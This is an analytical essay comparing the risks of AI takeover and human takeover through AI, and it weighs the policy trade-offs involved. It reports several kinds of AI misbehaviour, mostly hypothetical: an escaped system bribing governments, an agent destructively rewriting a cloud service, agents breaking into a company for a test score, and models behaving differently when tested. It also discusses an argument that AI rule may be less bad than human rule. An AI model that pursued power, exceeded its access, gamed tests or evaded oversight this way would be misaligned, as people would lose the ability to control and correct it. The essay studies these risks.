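Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will be reliably aligned. If it is aligned, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use it to seize power. If it is not, there is a 30% chance that it will seize power itself. The overall risk is then 5% for human takeover and 15% for AI takeover.

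If better training raises the chance of alignment to 90%, these risks become 9% and 3%. The total falls from 20% to 12%, but the risk of human takeover nearly doubles. If the 10% and 30% were swapped, making people the more dangerous party, the same improvement would raise the total from 20% to 28%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a trade-off but not a strict dilemma, because it matters whose wishes the system follows. A system that gave weight to everyone's interests would be much harder for its owner to turn against the public. Alignment can also be partial. With luck, a partly aligned system would be safe enough not to seize power and still be of little use to a dictator. But it might obey long enough to carry out one devastating attack and then pursue its own goals.

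Many alignment techniques work for whoever applies them, whatever that person wants. In 2022 Anthropic researchers warned that their method for training harmless models could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

### When one takeover leads to the other

A group might use AI to seize power and then lose control of the AI. The systems might share the group's goals during the coup but fail to adapt when those goals changed. By then the group would probably have shut down rival developers and silenced outside experts, who might have noticed the problem or helped to fix it.

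An AI system could also exploit human ambition to gain power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped system might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted might believe that it, rather than the AI system, was taking over.

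*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether someone has control therefore depends on who they are and which goal is at stake, and several parties can lose control at the same time. If a driver steals a delivery company's truck, the company loses control of the delivery but the driver still controls the truck. If he skids and crashes, neither controls the truck, although the company may still be able to deliver the goods in another one. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company can no longer deliver on time.

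People can lose control in the same way when an AI system fails, without the system gaining any. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers who relied on the service could not do what they had planned, but the agent gained no power over them. If a usurper ran the army, the banks and the power stations with copies of one model and that model failed, he, his opponents and the public could all lose control at once.

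This idea of losing control is broader than the usual one. An outage that engineers can repair within a day is far less serious than AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", a phrase from a statement quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, tentatively thinks that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He set out his reasons in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note:

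1. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models are unusually patient, honest and unselfish.
2. This difference has a cause that may last. Evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness in people, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI and can monitor it much more closely.
3. A person who seizes the world is probably more ruthless and self-obsessed than most. An AI system that does so has shown that it won't accept human control, but it may still have fairly good values.
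4. People are more likely to be cruel out of revenge or sadism.
5. A very capable AI system would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by taking its advice.

Davidson accepts that AI systems that seize power could still be worse rulers than people who do, because the values of future AI systems are so uncertain. Suppose a score out of 100 measures how well someone would rule. People are equally likely to score 40, 50 or 60, and AI systems are equally likely to score 10, 80 or 90. The average AI system scores higher than the average person, but the worst AI system scores much lower than the worst person. The table shows how the average score of those who seize power depends on how strongly a takeover selects for bad values.

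| Who seizes power | Average AI victor | Average human victor |
|---|---|---|
| All three types, equally often | 60 | 50 |
| The worst type, twice as often as each of the others | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Only the worst type | 10 | 40 |

Davidson thinks selection is weaker for AI. In his view, whether a system seizes power depends mostly on whether it cooperates and respects the law, and developers might fail to teach it to do either but still give it decent goals. If the middle row is right for AI and the bottom row for people, the AI victor scores 47.5 and the human victor 40. His conclusion therefore depends on willingness to seize power being a worse sign in a person than in an AI, which nobody has measured.

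He also doubts that future systems will be as kind as today's chatbots. Developers may increasingly train them on tasks that a computer program marks, which rewards finishing the job more than treating people well. Such systems might use the future for something of almost no value to people. OpenAI's agents, which broke into another company for a test score, are consistent with this worry. Good behaviour today is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

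Perhaps the best reply to Davidson is that human rulers share human needs. A dictator needs clean air and food, and probably has family or friends whom he wants to live well, so even a very selfish ruler would have reasons to keep some people alive and happy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people flourish only in very specific conditions, so most of the goals an AI system might have would be bad for them. The system could harm people without hating them, and the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose nest lies where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam. Davidson answers that AI systems learn concepts that people also use, so they will probably care about things that people can recognise and mostly approve of.

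The ranking also depends on which outcome one fears most. An indifferent AI system might kill everyone, while a vengeful ruler might keep people alive to make them suffer. History shows how cruel human rulers can be, but no AI system has ever ruled, so there is no record to compare with theirs. Davidson gives good reasons not to treat human takeover as the safe alternative, but there is too little evidence to say that it would be worse than AI takeover.

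### The view that nobody would rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody could use superintelligence to rule, because nobody could control it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the systems end up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but supply almost no energy. A superhuman system might likewise pursue something that only resembles what its developers rewarded. If so, it would make little difference whether a tyrant or a democracy built it first.

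A review in Lawfare objects that this thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The last question is especially important for a takeover by humans. Systems that only match human experts might be enough for a coup, and their owners might still be able to control them. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a small group could seize power before it arrived.

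### Policies that pull in opposite directions

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating powerful AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, though some people hope to avoid both rule by a few and loss of human control by choosing the right number of AI developers.

A single national project would end the race between a country's own companies. Its staff would have less reason to rush safety tests, and a dangerous system could escape from fewer places. But one chain of command would control the country's best AI, which would make a human takeover easier. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with general human abilities. More recent American statements have favoured winning the race, but not necessarily by merging the companies. In 2026 President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!",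 and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rival countries.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing because the United States might lose, a rival might start a war to avoid falling behind, and both sides might neglect safety and lose control of their systems. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American project designed to beat China could change that, so it might make international competition more dangerous even as it reduces the danger from domestic competition.

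Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for a small group to keep the technology to itself. But it also lets anyone remove the safety training, and nobody can recall or switch off all the copies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. Zuckerberg urged the US government in August 2026 to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times report *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, gives open models more qualified support, crediting them with preventing concentration but saying they require strong defences against misuse.

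One of CFG's fictional scenarios shows how open release might backfire. A company publishes a powerful model with safeguards designed to resist tampering, but a research group soon breaks them. Hackers use the altered versions in a wave of ransomware attacks, and governments ban the publication of large models. Smaller businesses then have to buy protection from the companies that kept their models closed, which makes those companies stronger.

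Stricter security would protect a model's weights from thieves, who could otherwise retrain the model as freely as the company that built it. It would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of a company's computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defended stricter security partly as a way to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But theft is one way for rivals to catch up, so preventing it would help the leading group stay ahead. Secrecy could also prevent audits for hidden loyalties, unless governments required companies to admit approved auditors.

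An agreed slowdown could reduce both risks, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and legislators more time to limit what its owners can do with it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety on its own and in cooperation with other countries. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's review of their book contrasts the two with "incrementalists", who make moderate proposals to stay on good terms with governments and companies.

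A slowdown could still make a human takeover easier if one country secretly broke the agreement and gained a lead it could not have won in an open race. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor chips and data centres around the world, and whoever directed the inspectors would have great power over who could develop AI. Rival governments could share that power so that none could abuse it alone, but any government able to block a decision could also protect its own secret project.
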